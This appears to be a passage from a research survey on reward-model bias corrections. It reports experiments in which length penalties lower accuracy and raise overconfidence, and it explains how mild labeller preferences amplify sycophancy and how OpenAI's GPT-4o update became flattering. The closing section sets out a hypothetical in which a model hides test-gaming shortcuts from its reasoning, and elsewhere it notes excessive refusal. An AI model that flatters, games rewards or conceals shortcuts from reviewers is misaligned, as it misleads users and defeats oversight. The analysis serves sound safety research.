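Lamparth and colleagues also looked for substitution in real training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps, using the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO and the Llama-based Skywork-V2 reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each answer's score for every 100 tokens, and ran each setting four times with different random seeds.

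| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
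| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have approved it. Training without the penalty left TriviaQA accuracy and stated confidence close to their original levels, so the penalty caused the decline.

Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with the strongest penalty. Most of this increase came from accuracy, which fell by 0.15, while confidence rose by only 0.04. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution because a second cue rose while the true reward, represented by TriviaQA accuracy, fell. The result fits their definition, but it does not prove that the policy became less accurate because the reward model favours confidence. They did not measure how much the scores depended on stated confidence,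 or whether the policy refused more questions.

The size of the harm is also uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and the experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The strongest penalty is also severe, subtracting 8 points for 100 extra tokens. By comparison, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that invented details raised this reward model's scores by 2.5 points on average. Under the milder penalty, the drop in accuracy from 0.56 to 0.52 could be due to chance.

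A developer could have found some warning signs before training. Scoring length-aligned and length-reversed pairs with the penalty included would probably have shown that the strongest penalty favours short answers too much. Fein and colleagues' hedging test had also shown that this reward model usually scores a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one. But a developer could not have predicted from either test that a length penalty would lower accuracy on short factual questions by 15 points, and the idea of combining the two results comes from hindsight.

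Other experiments suggest that the affected cue varies. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier experiments that trained three language models using PPO with the same kind of length penalty. The win rate still declined late in training. The remaining problem was excessive refusal, although the researchers showed this only through examples.

The direction of the change is also hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might favour flattery. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty had no significant effect on how often the policy gave in to an objecting user.

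### A published length correction under best-of-64

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) introduces a correction that fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from each score. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested it on five reward models. For each prompt, they sampled 64 answers from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and kept the highest-scoring one. The prompts were 512 general requests from AlpacaEval, where they adjusted the comparison for length, and 807 maths problems from GSM8K.

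Across the pooled AlpacaEval answers, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, before | Correlation within prompts, after | Win rate against uncorrected selection | Maths accuracy |
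|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 65.8% → 66.2% |

The two correlations can differ because some prompts attract both longer answers and higher scores. Suppose the average score for a prompt rises by 1 point per 100 tokens of average answer length, but scores rise by only 0.2 points per 100 tokens among answers to the same prompt. If seven-eighths of the variation in length lies between prompts, a straight line fitted to all the answers will have a slope of about 0.9 points per 100 tokens. After that line is subtracted, scores fall by 0.7 points per 100 tokens within each prompt, so the correction replaces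 a mild preference for long answers with a strong preference for short ones.

A reversed test is better than an overall correlation at finding this fault, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. If the test answers resembled the policy's, the three Skywork models would have started to do better on reversed pairs than on aligned ones. But the direction depends on the prompts. On the maths problems, all five reward models had a positive correlation within prompts after the correction.

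The effects on quality were mostly small. Lamparth and colleagues count the two win rates below 50% as failures because both are statistically significant, but the larger shortfall is only 1.8 points. They used the same correction setting for every reward model instead of tuning it. They did not measure other cues in the selected answers, so they cannot tell whether the two failures are substitution or overcorrection.

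They re-tested a second correction, developed by Fein, Lamparth and others, that removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal state. On AlpacaEval it brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five models. Answers selected with the correction beat those selected without it for four of the models, winning 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons, but won only 46.2% for the AllenAI model.

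Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in reward models or preference training. They found that the true reward fell in at least one setting for five of the works, though the evidence for two of those five comes only from their own re-test. Twelve others reported better policies but did not measure enough other cues to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence.

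These counts show how seldom researchers take the necessary measurements, not how often corrections fail. Many of the 25 works without a recorded failure may describe successful corrections. The few extra measurements that exist can still be informative. For instance, the answers Srivastava and colleagues selected with CROME refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 points more often than those selected with an uncorrected reward model, at every value of N.

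### How a small preference for agreement grows

Shapira and colleagues explain how a mild bias among labellers can become a strong habit in the policy. Consider prompts in which the user states a false belief, and pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Let q be the probability that labellers prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model fits their preferences exactly, the average difference in score between agreeing and correcting answers is

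average of log(q / (1 − q)) over such pairs.

Suppose labellers prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in every pair. The reward difference is log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2 points. If all agreeing answers get this advantage, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/β). A starting policy that agrees in 10% of its answers will agree in about 45% after training with β = 0.1, and in about 86% with β = 0.05.

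The same bias could look modest on a test. Suppose other features add differences in score between the two answers, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The reward model would then still rank the correction first in about 42% of pairs, not far below the 50% expected by chance. Agreement would still grow just as much during training if those other features varied equally among agreeing and correcting answers.

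The average in the formula can also be negative even when most labellers prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. If they prefer it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is about −0.09. Weak optimisation would then reduce agreement, but a developer who checks only how many pairs favour agreement would expect it to increase.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops agreement from rising above its starting level. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers when the user's belief is false. In the 55% example, a penalty of 0.2 points would keep agreement at 10% but would not make the starting policy less sycophantic.

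Applying the penalty requires a detector of agreement, and training against it rewards the policy for exploiting the detector's errors. A policy might learn to endorse a false belief indirectly, for example through what it emphasises. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the correction in training. Because the correction targets a single cue, it also carries the risk that Lamparth and colleagues describe, and developers should check other cues after using it.

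### Testing on the policy's own answers

Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a correction on policies that have responded to it. Combined with new reversed pairs, their advice gives the following procedure:

1. Choose two starting policies of different lineage, such as one based on Llama and one on Qwen.
2. Sample 64 answers per prompt from each. Select the best answer with the original reward model, then again with the corrected one.
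3. Measure the targeted cue in the selected answers, and at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy. Formatting and refusals are also worth counting.
4. Compare quality using people, or a judge that does not share the reward model's criteria.
5. Repeat the comparison with short reinforcement learning runs if the budget allows.
6. Have people read high-scoring answers, and build new reversed pairs from those that are bad.

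Two starting policies are used because the theorem's four cases differ only in the starting policy, and because Malik and colleagues got poor results with mismatched lineages. Agreement between the two policies' results does not guarantee the same result for a third.

Best-of-64 is a check that takes less compute than reinforcement learning, but it can only select answers that the starting policy already writes. It moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most about 3.2, whereas reinforcement learning can move it much further and make rare behaviors common. A short training run may therefore reveal changes that best-of-64 does not.

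Detecting side effects takes a fair number of prompts. If flattery rises from 10% to 15% of answers, the margin of error on that 5-point rise is about 4.6 points with 400 separate prompts per condition, and 2.3 points with 1,600. Using the same prompts in both conditions usually narrows the margin. Counting tokens or headings in 1,600 answers takes almost no effort, but detecting flattery requires judges, whose errors must also be checked.

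Developers should also report the spread of scores before and after the correction. If the correction shrinks all score differences, the policy may look less biased only because training had less effect.

If quality falls, Lamparth and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a quarter, half and three-quarters of the correction. If one of these gives better results than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed useful information along with the cue, as when long answers are better because they contain necessary detail.

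The sixth step matters because the starting policy's answers may contain hardly any examples of the failure. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses the similar problem of choosing which answers experts should label to repair a faulty judge. In the paper's simplified model, the judge overrates a set of rare bad answers, and each expert label corrects the judge for one answer.

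Suppose there are 100 such answers, which together make up 1% of what the starting policy writes. Their theorem implies that even with about 7,100 labels on the starting policy's answers, the repaired judge will very probably still be unsafe. Strong enough optimisation against it will make at least 10% of the trained policy's answers bad, and this share approaches 100% as optimisation gets stronger. Their own sampling method draws answers from a policy optimised against the faulty judge and gives extra weight to those this policy writes rarely. With this method, about 1,540 labels are enough to correct all 100 errors with 95% probability.

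Dandapanthula and colleagues report the same pattern in experiments on clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task. Reward hacking persisted when they used labels on the starting model's answers, but decreased when they used labels chosen by their method. The theory assumes that the true reward stays within a certain distance of the judge's score, an assumption developers usually cannot verify. It is also about repairing a judge, so it applies to reversed tests only by analogy.

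A builder can make a reversed pair by taking a bad answer from the optimised policy that the reward model scored highly, then finding or writing a better answer to the same prompt that lacks the suspected cue. The reward model's accuracy on these pairs will be low because the builder picked answers that it overrates. The pairs are suitable for comparing later versions of the reward model, but estimating how often the current one fails requires a random sample of the optimised policy's answers.

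Even the full procedure covers only measured cues. A developer can conclude from a good result only that no substitution appeared among those cues, for the starting policies and optimisation strength tested.

### OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update

In spring 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI later attributed the problem to several changes that together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI said these ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

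OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare versions on live users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Willison (2025), commenting on the account, thought the biggest mistake was letting these results overrule testers' impressions of the model.

The A/B tests were a weak safeguard against this fault. If users like flattering answers, they will tend to reward flattery both in their thumbs-up ratings and when comparing two versions. Thumbs-up ratings may carry a further risk because users are rating answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues suggest that such feedback is more likely to encourage sycophancy, since the person who wrote the prompt may share the mistake that the answer should correct, but nobody has tested this.

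A reversed test for flattery could plausibly have caught the problem if OpenAI had scored the test pairs with the whole reward. The primary reward signal might have passed the test by itself, since OpenAI says it worked against sycophancy. OpenAI's account does not give the actual numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose an honest correction scores 1 point higher than a flattering answer on the primary reward and 1.5 points lower on predicted user feedback. With weights of 80% and 20%, the correction leads by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 points. With equal weights, it trails by 0.25 points. Because changing the weights can reverse the ranking even when the components stay the same, a developer has to repeat the test whenever the weights change.

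Some of this judgement does not depend on hindsight. Researchers had already described sycophancy in language models, OpenAI says it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o, and a rule to test the complete reward would have made sense in advance. Assuming that the test would have contained the right kind of flattery does depend on hindsight, because pairs about factual mistakes might have missed excessive praise or emotional validation. So does assuming that the bias was large enough to fail a pass mark chosen beforehand.

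Measuring the updated model directly might have been more reliable. OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same prompts and counted how often each flattered the user, without examining the reward. This would have covered any effect of training, though testing the effect of memory would have required prompts with a conversation history.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to use training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, broaden its evaluations, and give users more opportunities to test models before release. More user testing will help only if OpenAI records specific faults as well as which version people prefer.

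### When a penalty reaches the model's reasoning

A penalty can also backfire when it applies to the wrong part of a model's output. Suppose a developer penalises shortcuts, such as code that passes a test without solving the problem, but the penalty accidentally applies to the model's written reasoning. The model can then avoid the penalty by taking the same shortcuts without mentioning them. A developer who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would overestimate the improvement.

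This hypothetical case resembles substitution, because penalising a visible sign of bad behaviour can make concealment more common. Unlike in the length experiments, the fault lies in where the penalty applies, so testing an ordinary reward model would not reveal it.

A suitable reversed pair would contain two attempts that take the same shortcut, only one of which mentions it in its reasoning. That attempt is better because a reviewer can catch the problem, but a penalty for mentioning shortcuts would lower its score. Scoring such pairs with the penalty switched on would probably expose the fault before training. The test would need to include the reasoning and use the reward exactly as the training run applies it, because a test of the reward the developer intended to use would miss the fault.

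The pair is easy to design only if a developer already suspects that the penalty affects the reasoning. Without first guessing which part of the reward had gone wrong, the developer could compare what the model did with what it wrote, on tasks where a program can detect shortcuts independently. This check could be run on a sample of answers throughout training.
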